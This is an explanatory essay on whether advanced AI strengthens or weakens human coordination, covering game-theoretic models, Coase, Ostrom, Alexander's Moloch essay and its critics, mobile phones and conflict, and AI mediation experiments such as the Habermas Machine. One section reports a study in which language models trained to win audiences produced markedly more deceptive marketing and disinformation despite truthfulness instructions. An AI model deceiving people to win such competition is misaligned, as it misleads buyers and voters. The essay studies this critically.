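# Whether advanced AI strengthens or weakens humanity's capacity to coordinate

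## What coordination requires and the two claims about AI

Coordination means several parties acting together so that each does better than if all acted separately. Drivers coordinate by keeping to the same side of the road. Fishers who limit their catch and states that cap their arsenals also coordinate, but each party has some temptation to break the arrangement, so part of the task is keeping it. People often fail to coordinate, and failure can leave everyone worse off, as when fish stocks collapse, states spend heavily on arms races, or neighbours spend more on lawyers than their dispute was worth.

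Writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it will make coordination failures rarer or more common. Some expect it to make agreements much easier to find, negotiate and police. Others expect it to intensify competition between companies and between states until nobody can risk holding back. Both groups draw on older theory, mostly from economics and political science, about why people who would all gain from an agreement still fail to make or keep one.

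### Matching and temptation

In a matching problem, everyone gains by doing the same thing, and the difficulty is settling which thing. For example, it matters little whether a country drives on the left or the right, as long as everyone there does the same. Once the custom exists, it needs little policing, because a driver who breaks it endangers himself first. At the start, people lack information about each other, which a signpost, a phone call or a habit can supply. Matching can still fail if two firms each want their own plug to become the standard, or if a few million people have no practical way to hear of the same plan on the same day.

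Temptation problems are harder to solve. Each party gains by cheating whatever the others do, so the problem remains even when everyone understands the plan perfectly. The usual model is a two-player game called the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two rival AI companies agree to test every new model for six months before releasing it. Each can then keep the agreement or release its model early.

| | The rival tests | The rival rushes |
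|---|---|---|
| A company that tests gets | 3 | 0 |
| A company that rushes gets | 5 | 1 |

If the rival tests, a company gets 5 by rushing and 3 by testing. If the rival rushes, the company gets 1 by rushing and 0 by testing. Rushing is better in both cases, so two sensible companies both rush and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both tested. A promise made beforehand doesn't change these numbers.

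An inspector can change these payoffs. If the inspector catches cheating with probability *p* and fines the cheat an amount *F*, a cheat loses *p* × *F* on average. Cheating a cooperator then brings 5 − *pF*, which is no better than the 3 from cooperating once *pF* reaches 2. Against a rival who also cheats, a *pF* of 1 is enough. So when *pF* is at least 2, cooperating is at least as good as cheating whatever the other company does. An inspector who catches one cheat in five needs a fine of 10 to reach that threshold, while one who catches four in five needs only 2.5. The smaller fine matters in practice because large fines are hard to collect, since a company can go bankrupt and a state can refuse to pay.

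Suppose technology raises the prize for cheating a cooperator from 5 to 9, perhaps because a six-month lead now wins most of the market. The expected fine, *pF*, must then reach 9 − 3 = 6.

Companies that expect to meet again can also punish cheating by refusing to cooperate afterward. Suppose the game repeats forever, and each company cooperates until the other cheats, then never cooperates again. Let *w* be the weight a company gives to the next round compared with the present one (at *w* = 0.9, a gain of 10 next round counts as 9 today). Steady cooperation is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which sums to 3/(1 − *w*). Cheating brings 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which sums to 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation is worth at least as much as cheating when *w* is 0.5 or more. If the prize for cheating is 9 instead of 5, *w* must be at least 0.75.

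| Prize for cheating a cooperator | *p* × *F* must reach | Fine needed at *p* = 0.2 | Fine needed at *p* = 0.8 | Least weight on the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 6 | 30 | 7.5 | 0.75 |

(With the prize at 9, the two companies could in principle do better still by taking turns to cheat, which averages 4.5 a round. That would need an agreement of its own, and the example leaves it aside.)

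Inspectors also make mistakes and fine some honest companies. If an honest company gets a fine with probability *q*, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *F* ≥ 2, so fines don't deter cheating if inspectors fine everyone. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) gives the example of two herders who share a meadow. Each earns 10 if both keep their herds within what the grass can bear and nothing if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, he earns 11 and the other loses 1. A government fine of 2 for overgrazing solves the problem if the government never errs. If it judges correctly only 70 per cent of the time, both herders go back to overgrazing and end up at −1.4 each, which is worse than the zero they would earn with no government. The fine works only if the government is right more than 75 per cent of the time.

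AI could change nearly every term in this formula. It could raise *p* and lower *q* by reading records faster than any auditor, but it would lower *p* if violators used the same ability to hide violations. If AI makes a lead more valuable, the gain from cheating grows. And if a company believes that whoever wins this round wins for good, *w* drops towards zero and the threat of later retaliation stops deterring it. AI could therefore help or harm coordination, and the formula doesn't show which of these changes will be larger.

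### Four steps and what they cost

Every agreement, from a house sale to an arms treaty, has to get through four steps:

1. The parties find one another and learn what each wants.
2. They settle terms.
3. They make promises that will be kept.
4. They check compliance and punish breach.

Matching problems mostly get stuck at the first two steps, while temptation causes failures at the last two. A promise that gets past the third step is a credible commitment, meaning that others can rely on it because breaking it is impossible or would not benefit whoever made it. The checking in the fourth step is called verification. The steps also depend on each other. For example, a company that expects good verification later can risk promising more now.

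Each step takes time and money, and the economist Ronald Coase made these costs, which economists call transaction costs, central to his account of how markets work. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) wrote that anyone who wants to trade has to find out whom to deal with, tell them so and on what terms, negotiate, draw up a contract, and inspect to make sure the other side observes it. In *The Firm, the Market, and the Law*, Coase (1988) quoted a shorter list by Carl Dahlman: "search and information costs, bargaining and decision costs, policing and enforcement costs".

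In Coase's example, a neighbour's cattle stray into a farmer's crops. The farmer spends $10 to grow a crop worth $12, a profit of $2. The cattle trample $3 worth of it, and the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage. The cattle-raiser would therefore pay anything under $3 for the farmer to leave that land idle, and the farmer would accept anything over $2, so both gain if they agree on $2.50. If the cattle-raiser were not liable, the farmer would be left with $9 of crops for $10 of costs and would stop planting anyway. The land lies idle under either law, but the farmer is paid for leaving it idle only if the cattle-raiser is liable.

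All this assumes that bargaining is free. The deal creates a joint gain of $1, so if finding each other, haggling and drafting an agreement cost more than that, the deal never happens and the cattle keep trampling the farmer's crops. Coase thought such costs were high enough to prevent a great many trades. He saw firms and government regulation as two alternatives to bargaining, since in both someone in charge decides. He did not think cheap bargaining would eliminate rules. Commodity and stock exchanges, the textbook examples of a free market, regulate their traders in great detail, and Coase suspected that they do so largely to keep transaction costs down.

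The farmer and the cattle-raiser in the example live under courts that will enforce their agreement, so the third step is easy for them. Two rival states have no such court, and AI would not give them one just by making bargaining easier.

### Commons that govern themselves

If temptation is the trouble, an obvious remedy is a power above the parties that makes them behave. The ecologist Garrett Hardin, whose 1968 article popularized the phrase "the tragedy of the commons", proposed this remedy for shared pastures and much else, and called such a power Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, is the same remedy on a global scale. A rival school wanted to divide the pasture into private plots.

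Ostrom thought that both schools took too much for granted. Herders who use the same meadow year after year can often change the rules, unlike the prisoners in the original story, whom the district attorney has locked up. In her own version of the game, the herders negotiate a contract and pay somebody to enforce it. Enforcement is another transaction cost, and the arrangement holds as long as each herder's share of it stays below 10, the amount that cooperation is worth to him. The herders also know the meadow and can see each other's animals, unlike a distant official.

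Her first real case was the inshore fishery at Alanya, on the Turkish coast, with about 100 fishers. By the early 1970s they were fighting over the best sites, at times violently, and wasting money in the race to reach them. Members of the local cooperative began to experiment, and after more than a decade the fishers had a working system. Each September they list the usable sites, spaced so that one net does not block the fish from the next, and draw lots for them. Until January, while the fish migrate west, each boat moves one site east every day. After January the fish turn back and the boats move one site west every day, so that everyone gets a turn at the good sites.

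The policing is clever because a fisher with a good site for the day will be there early, so anyone who sneaks in on the wrong day runs into the person he is cheating. In the formula, *p* is close to 1, and keeping it there takes almost no effort. The fishers settled the few violations at the coffeehouse. *Alanya Coastal Fishery* (Mancha Cisneros, Brady, Vallury and colleagues, 2025) lists the penalties as social sanctions, exclusion from future lotteries and sometimes threats of violence. The fishers deposit their agreement with the mayor and the local gendarme, but it is not legally binding.

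Alanya had a matching problem as well as a temptation problem, because boats had to be assigned to sites. Mancha Cisneros and colleagues count 37 boats sharing 34 sites in 1983. Crews that drew no site rested, mended nets or fished with longlines until their turn came. Kaivanto (2018) models such lotteries as a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal assigns each player an action and no player gains by ignoring it while the others comply. On this reading, the lottery reduces the need for fines, because a boat that leaves its own site for an occupied one can usually expect trouble there.

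One fishery does not prove that people can always manage by themselves. Mancha Cisneros and colleagues found no record of how the Alanya system has fared since the original studies. Ostrom herself insisted that only some groups escape the trap. She suggested that others fail because their members cannot talk to each other or expect no common future, because powerful members profit from the current situation, or because outside changes arrive too fast for the group to adjust its rules. The last reason bears directly on AI, given that 100 fishers in one bay needed ten years to work out their rules.

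### The two claims

The hopeful claim is that AI will make all four steps easier, and that many agreements now out of reach will follow. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes AI systems that introduce people whose wants fit together, bargain on their behalf, settle disputes quickly, and inspect confidential records to confirm that a party has kept its word without passing the records on. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, goes further in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He argues that societies have turned to central planners mainly because millions of people had no practical way to bargain with one another. With AI agents to bargain for them, he argues, they could settle many conflicts directly, as Coase and Ostrom in their different ways had hoped. *Preparing for the Intelligence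 Explosion*, a 2025 paper, suggests that AI diplomats could broker deals among rival powers that are now blocked by transaction costs, human negotiators' limited time and unequal information. Forethought adds that better coordination may be close to necessary for getting through the arrival of powerful AI safely, but warns that price-fixers and coup plotters could use some of the same tools.

The pessimistic claim, which Scott Alexander's essay on Moloch made famous, is that technology intensifies competition faster than it helps people reach agreements. AI increases the reward for getting ahead, and a party that holds back for the sake of safety or decency risks losing to one that does not. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also discusses more conscientious actors lowering their standards to keep up, and AI making blackmail and extortion much easier. Spreading capable AI among many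 parties may not help. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) warns that many interacting systems can race to the bottom, collude or deadlock, and that each additional system adds another possible point of failure. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats the race to build AI as a coordination failure even for companies that dismiss the risk of catastrophe, because they still duplicate each other's research, bid up the pay of the same few specialists and spend money on data centres that a single breakthrough could devalue. The technical obstacles to verifying an agreement between them are the same whatever they believe about the danger.

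## The Moloch essay and the claim that technology wears coordination down

The best-known statement of the pessimistic claim is *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay that the psychiatrist Scott Alexander posted on his blog in July 2014. In the Bible, Moloch is a god to whom people sacrifice their children. The poet Allen Ginsberg used the name in *Howl* for whatever fills cities with prisons, smokestacks and asylums. Alexander uses it for competition that makes everyone worse off and that no participant can stop.

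He invents a country with two rules to show that people can keep up a system they all hate. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against one or fails to enforce one. Every citizen would like to stop, but the shocks go on because each expects the others to enforce the rules.

### Multipolar traps

Most of the essay describes a more ordinary process. People compete for something, and one of them finds he can get ahead by giving up something else they all value. The others then have to copy him or lose. Once they have all copied him, nobody is ahead any more, and the thing they gave up is gone. Alexander calls this a multipolar trap ("multipolar" because power lies with several parties, none of which can give the others orders) and lists fourteen examples.

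One of the essay's examples is a lake with 1,000 separately owned fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm, including itself, $1 a month. If they all pollute, none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700. Then an owner called Steve switches his filter off. He earns $999 while the others earn $699, and they soon copy him. The owners sign a pact to bring the filters back, but an owner called Mike breaks it, and the lake fills with waste again.

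When *n* farms run filters, a farm without one earns *n* dollars a month and a farm with one earns *n* − 300.

| Farms running filters | A farm with a filter earns | A farm without one earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $0 |
| 301 | $1 | $301 |
| 700 | $400 | $700 |
| 999 | $699 | $999 |
| 1,000 | $700 | – |

Whatever the others do, an owner who switches off his filter saves $300 a month and loses $1 to his own waste, so he gains $299. This is a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players, and an expected fine of $299 a month would remove the incentive to switch off. Any group of more than 300 farms that could make its members run their filters would also do better than if no farm filtered, although the farms outside the group would do better still.

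Arms races work the same way, except that there is no inspector. Alexander says large countries spend anywhere from 5 to 30 per cent of their budgets on defence. He argues that in peacetime this spending only takes money away from health, education and economic growth. But a country that spends too little risks invasion by a neighbour that spends more, and no single country can make the rest disarm.

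### Four brakes, and what technology does to them

Alexander gives four reasons why life hasn't already sunk to bare survival if traps are so common, and then asks how better technology would affect each.

The first is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the animals that find it live in plenty until enough others arrive to finish it. He thinks humanity is in a similar period, with enough to spare that people can spend time on art, philosophy and love without losing out to rivals who don't. Technology produced much of this surplus, but he expects it to use the surplus up eventually. If someone learns to run human-like minds on computers, those minds could copy themselves until they filled all the available hardware and each had just enough to keep running.

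Physical limits are the second brake. A slave owner who refuses his slaves food and sleep gets less work out of them, and a sect that wants as many children as possible still has to wait nine months for each. In Alexander's examples, technology loosens these limits through stimulants for slaves who need sleep, satellite trackers for those who run away, and finally a robot that needs neither food nor rest.

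Third, some competition happens to serve people. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to grow coffee that Americans will drink and offer wages that Ethiopians will accept, even if its owner is ruthless. This protection lasts only while the owner needs both groups. If a pesticide raises yields but makes drinkers ill without their knowing why, he has a reason to use it. If he buys a robot that picks coffee more cheaply, he no longer needs the workers. Alexander sees the same weakness in democracy. Politicians need votes, but better persuasion techniques let them win votes without governing well.

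Coordination, the last of the four, covers any arrangement that has rules and some way of punishing people who break them, including governments, guilds, religions, schools and groups of friends. He writes that technology "has the potential to seriously improve coordination efforts", since people can find each other online and start political movements. But this works only if the people coordinating have more than half of the available force on their side and nobody has found a trick that puts an activity beyond collective control. On the second condition, he worries about untraceable and unstoppable ways of selling things, which a civilisation might regret if they led to bioweapon attacks or accidents. A superintelligence would almost by definition prevent people from meeting the first condition, because it would hold most of the power itself.

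Alexander therefore claims that technology weakens the other three brakes and strengthens the fourth, coordination, too little to make up for them, not that it wears coordination down. In notes on the essay posted under Armstrong's *Moloch* (2014), a reader states the worry slightly differently: technology can improve coordination, but it can also make existing conflicts worse by giving every side more power. In the terms of the inspector example, Alexander expects the prize for cheating to grow faster than the expected fine, but he measures neither. He ends by hoping for a benevolent superintelligence, a "Gardener" strong enough to end the competition.

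### The stronger version

Kaj Sotala had made a harsher argument two years earlier in *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012). *Technology will destroy human nature* starts from a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself. He moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, let them multiply, and repeated this many times. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat or do anything else except reproduce, so the strands that copied themselves fastest took over. By Sotala's account, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220 after 74 generations.

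Sotala thinks technology will do the same to people. He argues that much of what people value about themselves survives because certain things are still impossible. Nobody can copy a good worker, so employers make do with workers who also want friends, games and families. Nobody can hand all their thinking to outside software or join their brain to someone else's. Once one of these things becomes possible, people who use it will tend to outcompete those who refuse, and the traits they no longer need will disappear. Alexander's second brake is part of this argument. Sotala also doubted that a singleton could stop the process, and he expected humanity to vanish, possibly within his lifetime.

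Even here, coordination doesn't decay. In one of Sotala's scenarios, large groups link their brains and coordinate far better than ordinary humans can, but their members are no longer separate persons. He fears that whatever coordinates best will not be recognisably human to people today. An agreement to prevent this would have to remain effective permanently, against every new kind of mind.

The argument depends heavily on the comparison with evolution. Unlike strands of RNA, people can sometimes see where a process is heading and agree to resist it, and they can forbid a technology before it spreads. When Sotala later considered turning the essay into a formal paper, he looked for a co-author who knew enough evolutionary biology to say whether the comparison made sense. The argument also depends on how fast the change happens. In his own example, fish in a dark cave take up to a few thousand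 years to lose their sight, and change that slow would leave people a long time to react. Minds that could copy themselves in an afternoon would leave people very little time, but nobody knows whether such minds are possible.

### How perfect is competition?

Alexander's traps are at their worst when competition is so fierce that it leaves no room for waste. In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the world mostly isn't like that. He goes through Alexander's list and finds that most communities get most people to do their share, that most military budgets stay at a reasonable fraction of the economy, and that local governments regularly pass rules that businesses dislike.

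*Perfect Competition*, the next post in Mowshowitz's series, turns this into an argument. Economists call competition perfect when there are many buyers and sellers, identical goods, full information, free entry and exit, and no transport costs. Prices then fall to the cost of production, and a producer who spends anything on other aims goes out of business. Mowshowitz accepts that such competition would destroy everything except the thing people compete over, but he concludes that actual competition must be imperfect because many other things that people value still exist.

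In *Imperfect Competition* (2019), he notes that the same packet of Kerrygold butter cost $3.19 at one Manhattan supermarket, $3.79 at another a block away, and about $4.49 at a third two blocks south. Shoppers don't compare every price and don't like walking, so a shop can charge more than its neighbour and survive. Farmers' markets have even more slack. A farmer who likes plum tomatoes will grow them even when another crop would pay better.

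Brendan Long, a reader, objected that this confuses value with the extra profit a seller makes when customers can't easily go elsewhere. If farmers sell food for what it costs to produce, the food still exists, and people eat better for less money. The objection is fair for butter, since the shopper who pays $1.30 more gets nothing for it. Mowshowitz answered that very strong efficiency would wipe out some good things that can exist only where there is slack.

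This reply is in tension with the hopeful claim about AI. The high search costs that explain the butter prices are among the transaction costs that Krier and Forethought want AI agents to remove. An agent that compared every shop in the city and ordered each item separately would make it much harder to charge $4.49. Mowshowitz himself imagines cheaper delivery and better information bringing the grocery trade closer to perfect competition. So AI could make agreements easier to reach while removing some of the slack that has let people ignore competitive pressure.

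Mowshowitz also argues that the worst traps don't last. If people are so hard pressed that they can't raise children, repair things or keep up their defences, the next shock brings down the social order and something else replaces it. He admits that this protection could fail in a more advanced and more static world, where shocks might stop coming, and that none of his reply would help against artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every domain.

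### A little unselfishness

Nintil, a blog, argues that Alexander's results depend on people being entirely selfish, and that cooperation can win if they are only 95 per cent selfish. In the country of electric shocks, someone would eventually tell his family that the system is absurd. Instead of killing him, they would agree and talk to friends they trusted, and people would stop obeying the rule one household at a time. This works only if informers are rare enough for the first conversation to be safe.

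The lake is a harder test because doing the right thing is expensive there, so a little unselfishness isn't enough. Suppose each owner counts a dollar lost by another owner as 5 cents lost by himself, which is one way to read "95 per cent selfish". His filter saves the other 999 owners $999 in total, which he values at $49.95, and it saves him $1. The filter is therefore worth about $51 to him but costs $300, so he still switches it off. He would need to value other people's dollars at about 30 cents each to keep it running voluntarily.

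The blogger's solution for the lake is a contract that binds nobody until all 1,000 owners have signed. Signing is safe because no owner can end up as the only one paying for a filter. Once everyone has signed, a court fines anyone who stops filtering. Each owner would earn $0 without the contract and $700 with it, so each one signs.

But the contract gives every owner a veto, so one owner could refuse to sign unless each of the others pays him $100 a month. He would then make $100,600 a month and the others $600 each. Nintil treats this as a question of who gets what, since the total is $700,000 either way, and leaves it to the courts. But if several owners try the same thing, there may be no deal. A contract that took effect at 900 signatures would remove the veto, but every owner would then rather be among the 100 who don't sign, earning $900, than among the 900 who do, earning $600.

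The solution also assumes a court, which rival states don't have. On arms races, Nintil instead points to history. Canada and Mexico could not stop an American invasion, but Nintil argues that the United States doesn't invade them because people, on the whole, no longer want wars. The post, from around the end of 2015, describes the world as moving towards less military spending. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and Europe's rearmament have since made that harder to believe.

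The reply's argument about commercial races is better supported. According to research the post cites, countries have not been undercutting each other on pollution standards, contrary to Alexander's model, although there is some evidence that they do so on job protection. In the discussion under his post, Armstrong suggested that fierce competition might not always favour the ruthless, because a society efficient enough to overrun its neighbours needs a great deal of internal coordination.

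Both critics make a good case that Alexander overstates how trapped people are now. This weakens his forecast only a little, because he also thinks the present is unusually safe and expects technology to end that safety. Nintil sets aside minds running on computers and a badly built superintelligence as problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, much as Mowshowitz does with artificial general intelligence. The remaining dispute is whether people's ability to coordinate will keep up as technology improves, and a technology that has already spread provides some evidence.

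### Mobile phones and insurgents

Mobile phones make it easier for anyone who has one, including armed groups, to find people, agree on a plan and check that they are following it. Mobile coverage spread across much of Africa in about two decades, and Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, asked whether violence had followed it. They used maps of coverage and records of where organised violence took place to compare small areas of the continent with and without a signal.

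They found that coverage "significantly and substantially increases the probability of violent conflict". Phone companies don't choose where to build at random, so simply comparing places with and without coverage could mislead. A busy town, for instance, may attract both masts and fighting. The two researchers therefore also followed the same areas over time, which removes the influence of fixed features of a place. They also used instrumental variables, a method that considers only the differences in coverage caused by some outside factor. The result held with both methods. These checks don't fully settle whether phones increase violence or only the reporting of it, since news of an attack travels more easily from a place with a signal.

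In Iraq the effect was the opposite. Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, compared data on the growth of the country's mobile network between 2004 and 2009 with records of insurgent attacks, and found that more mobile communication meant less insurgent violence overall. This was hard to predict from theory, because phones help insurgents plan but also let civilians inform on them and security forces intercept their calls.

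Both sides used the phones. Good Authority's *Will cell phones help insurgents or the regimes they oppose* mentions that insurgents used them to detonate roadside bombs and that commanders used them to monitor their own men. It also reports that intercepted calls helped American forces find Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaida in Iraq.

Insurgents also differed in how they treated mobile networks. Shapiro and Siegel point out in *Coordination and security* that attacks on the networks were a central part of the campaigns in Afghanistan and India, while insurgents in Iraq threatened phone companies that did too little to keep the network running. The Iraqi insurgents evidently thought that phones helped them. Phones may have helped them plan but helped their enemies more.

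Phones may help whichever side is better placed to use them, but the evidence for any particular mechanism is thin. Bailard (2015) repeated the African analysis with ethnic groups instead of locations, tested two possible explanations for the link with violence, and found mixed support for both.

Phones did not weaken coordination in either study. They seem to have helped armed groups act together in Africa, and civilians and soldiers act together against such groups in Iraq. The African result still counts against the hopeful claim, because better coordination within groups led to more fighting between them. Phones are also a limited guide to AI, because they made communication easier without greatly changing what the winner of a conflict could gain, and Alexander's forecast depends on that gain growing.

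### Training language models to win

In 2025, Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University tested Alexander's idea more directly in a paper named after it, *Moloch's Bargain*. They studied how training a language model to beat rivals for an audience affects its honesty. Their models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements, and social media posts about news stories. Other language models, playing members of the public, chose between competing versions, and El and Zou used those choices to train the models that wrote the texts. They then compared how often the texts were misleading before and after training.

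| Task | Gain in what the model competed for | Change in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models became more deceptive even though they were instructed to stay truthful. Training rewarded whatever the audience preferred, and some of that was false. This closely resembles Alexander's example of the plantation and its pesticide, where a product that is bad for customers can still sell because they can't tell the difference.

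The 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media means nearly three times as much as before, which may still be a small share of the posts if there was little to begin with. The audiences were also simulated, and real buyers or voters might be harder or easier to fool. Most importantly, El and Zou left out nearly everything that restrains a real seller. Their customers never came back angry, no regulator fined anyone, and the competing models had no way to agree on a standard of honesty. The experiment therefore shows that competition can push a model towards deception when nothing restrains it, but not how much restraint would prevent this. The gain in sales was only 6.3 per cent, so a modest fine or a few lost customers might have been enough to cancel it.

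## The Habermas Machine and AI mediation between people who disagree

El and Zou trained their models to win an audience away from rivals. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead trained a language model to write a statement that people on both sides of a question would accept. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), they named the system the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that rational people would come to agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

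The machine works like a mediator who sees each side in a separate room. Participants write to it privately, it proposes a text, and they never speak to one another. It helps with learning what each party wants and settling terms, the first two of the four steps that an agreement has to get through.

### How the machine writes a statement

A group of about five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person has five minutes to write a paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it. A language model then drafts sixteen possible group statements from all the paragraphs.

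A second, smaller model then gives each draft a score for each person, predicting how much that person would agree with it. The researchers trained this model on rankings by earlier participants, using a standard formula: if one draft scores *d* points more than another for some person, the predicted chance that she prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), or about 73 per cent for a gap of one point. Sorting the drafts by score gives a predicted ranking for each person, and a voting rule combines the rankings.

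In a hypothetical example, three people consider three drafts. Draft A would lower the voting age to 16 for every election. Draft B would keep it at 18 and teach more politics in schools. Draft C would try 16 in local elections and then review the results.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | C | B |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cleo | C | A | B |

Counting only first choices gives a three-way tie. The machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. C beats A two to one because Ben and Cleo prefer it, and it beats B two to one because Ana and Cleo prefer it. C therefore wins, although only Cleo ranks it first.

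In bigger groups, the pairwise results can form a circle. Suppose nine people rank three drafts, and A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. With three drafts, the Schulze method in effect ignores the narrowest result, here C's win over A, so A wins. The method also prevents near-copies of a draft from splitting its support, which is useful when a model writes sixteen drafts at a time.

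The system repeats the simulated election to produce several statements (four, according to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), which reuses some of the data). The participants then vote for the first time by ranking these statements. The same rule used in the simulated elections picks the winner, and each person privately writes a criticism of it. The model uses the criticisms to draft new statements, and the group votes again. Finally, everyone chooses between the first winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

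### What the experiments found

The experiments took place in 2023 with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. The machine ran on versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model that current models far surpass. But a newer model would not automatically be a better mediator. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is larger and more modern, did worse than the researchers' own system when given the task without special training. A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), attributes most of the approval that the statements won to the simulated election.

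To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. Mediators had some training and earned a bonus for each statement that the group liked best. Group members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent, a modest lead over amateurs. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the statements summed up the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view.

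Revising the statements in response to criticism improved them. In three further sets of groups, with a total of 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. To check whether people just liked whatever came last, the researchers ran another experiment in which some revisions came from a version of the machine that was not given the criticisms. Participants ranked those revisions lower than the ones that took the criticisms into account.

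The researchers also measured agreement within groups, as the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and a unanimous group scores 100. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise is roughly equivalent to one person changing sides in every five discussions. In the first of the three sets, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

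In a comparison set of 75 groups, participants read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not change. But they did not talk to each other either, so the experiment cannot show whether the machine does better than ordinary conversation. Opinions converged similarly in the rounds where the human mediator beat the machine, so the mediation itself may matter more than who does it.

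On average, 29 per cent of a group held the minority view. The researchers placed each text on a scale between "yes" and "no" and estimated how much weight the group's statement gave to minority opinions. The weight was 0.29 in the first statements, matching the minority's share, and 0.36 in the revised ones. People's own opinions moved more often towards the majority than the minority. In rounds that began with disagreement, the majority grew 29 to 32 per cent of the time and the minority 20 to 26 per cent.

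The last experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions. Unlike a real assembly, they heard no experts. Agreement within groups rose about as much as in the earlier experiments. On some questions, separate groups also moved in the same direction. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change.

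### Live discussions and public consultations

Several later experiments put a language model into a live group chat. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 414 people, in groups of three, had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some facts that the others lacked. These facts pointed each member to a different candidate, so a group could work out the right answer only by pooling what they knew. The AI didn't know the answer. It summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon.

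Without the AI, 15 of 46 groups chose the right candidate unanimously. With it, 26 of 46 did, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. With so few groups, the true effect could be anywhere from small to very large.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result, that facilitation by an AI did not significantly increase agreement. In the study, 879 people, also in groups of three, were asked to divide a real donation budget of $7,200 among charities after five-minute discussions. Groups that agreed more had more influence on where the money went. Participants preferred having the AI facilitator, mostly because they felt it included everyone, but neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation. The AI also shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage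 points.

The difference may come from the tasks. In the hiring experiment, members earned a bonus only if all three picked the right candidate, so they wanted the same thing and lacked only each other's information. People dividing money among charities may simply want different things, and five minutes of better-organised chat won't change that. The comparison is loose, since the two experiments also used different models and instructions. Even sharing information doesn't always improve the decision. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an earlier experiment of the same general kind, found that an AI facilitator brought out more information but didn't solve the problem of how groups use it.

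People who have not tried AI facilitation tend to be wary of it. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025), a survey experiment in Germany, found that people were less willing to join a discussion if an AI would facilitate it, and expected the discussion to be worse.

Public bodies mostly use AI for simpler work than mediation. The OECD and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung studied 50 cases in 22 countries and found that the most widespread uses were analysing comments, answering citizens' questions and translating (*Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives*, 2026). In Cambridge in the United Kingdom, an AI tool roughly halved the time it took to analyse responses to a consultation. In Finland, more than 18,000 people took part in a consultation on Polis, a platform that groups participants by how they vote on each other's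 statements.

In a trial in the London borough of Camden, more than 1,200 residents told the council what would matter most to them if they needed social care. Forty-one of them, chosen at random to reflect the borough's population, discussed the subject in three online sessions. The organisers then took the resulting ideas back to the wider public. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, written partway through the trial, reports that participants liked the sessions and got to know each other, though several wished they could have seen each other during the audio-only part. The trial has no comparison group, so it can't show how much the technology contributed.

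### Agreeing on a statement and keeping an agreement

If the thousand fish-farm owners in Alexander's example used the Habermas Machine, they would probably all endorse a statement that the lake should be clean and that every farm should run a filter. But each owner would still gain $299 a month by switching off his own filter.

Nobody in the DeepMind experiments faced a temptation like this. In the citizens' assembly, support for a higher minimum wage rose from 77 to 85 per cent, but the participants gave up nothing by expressing support. The charity experiment used real money, but not the participants' own. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about the last two steps of an agreement, making promises that people will keep and checking that they do.

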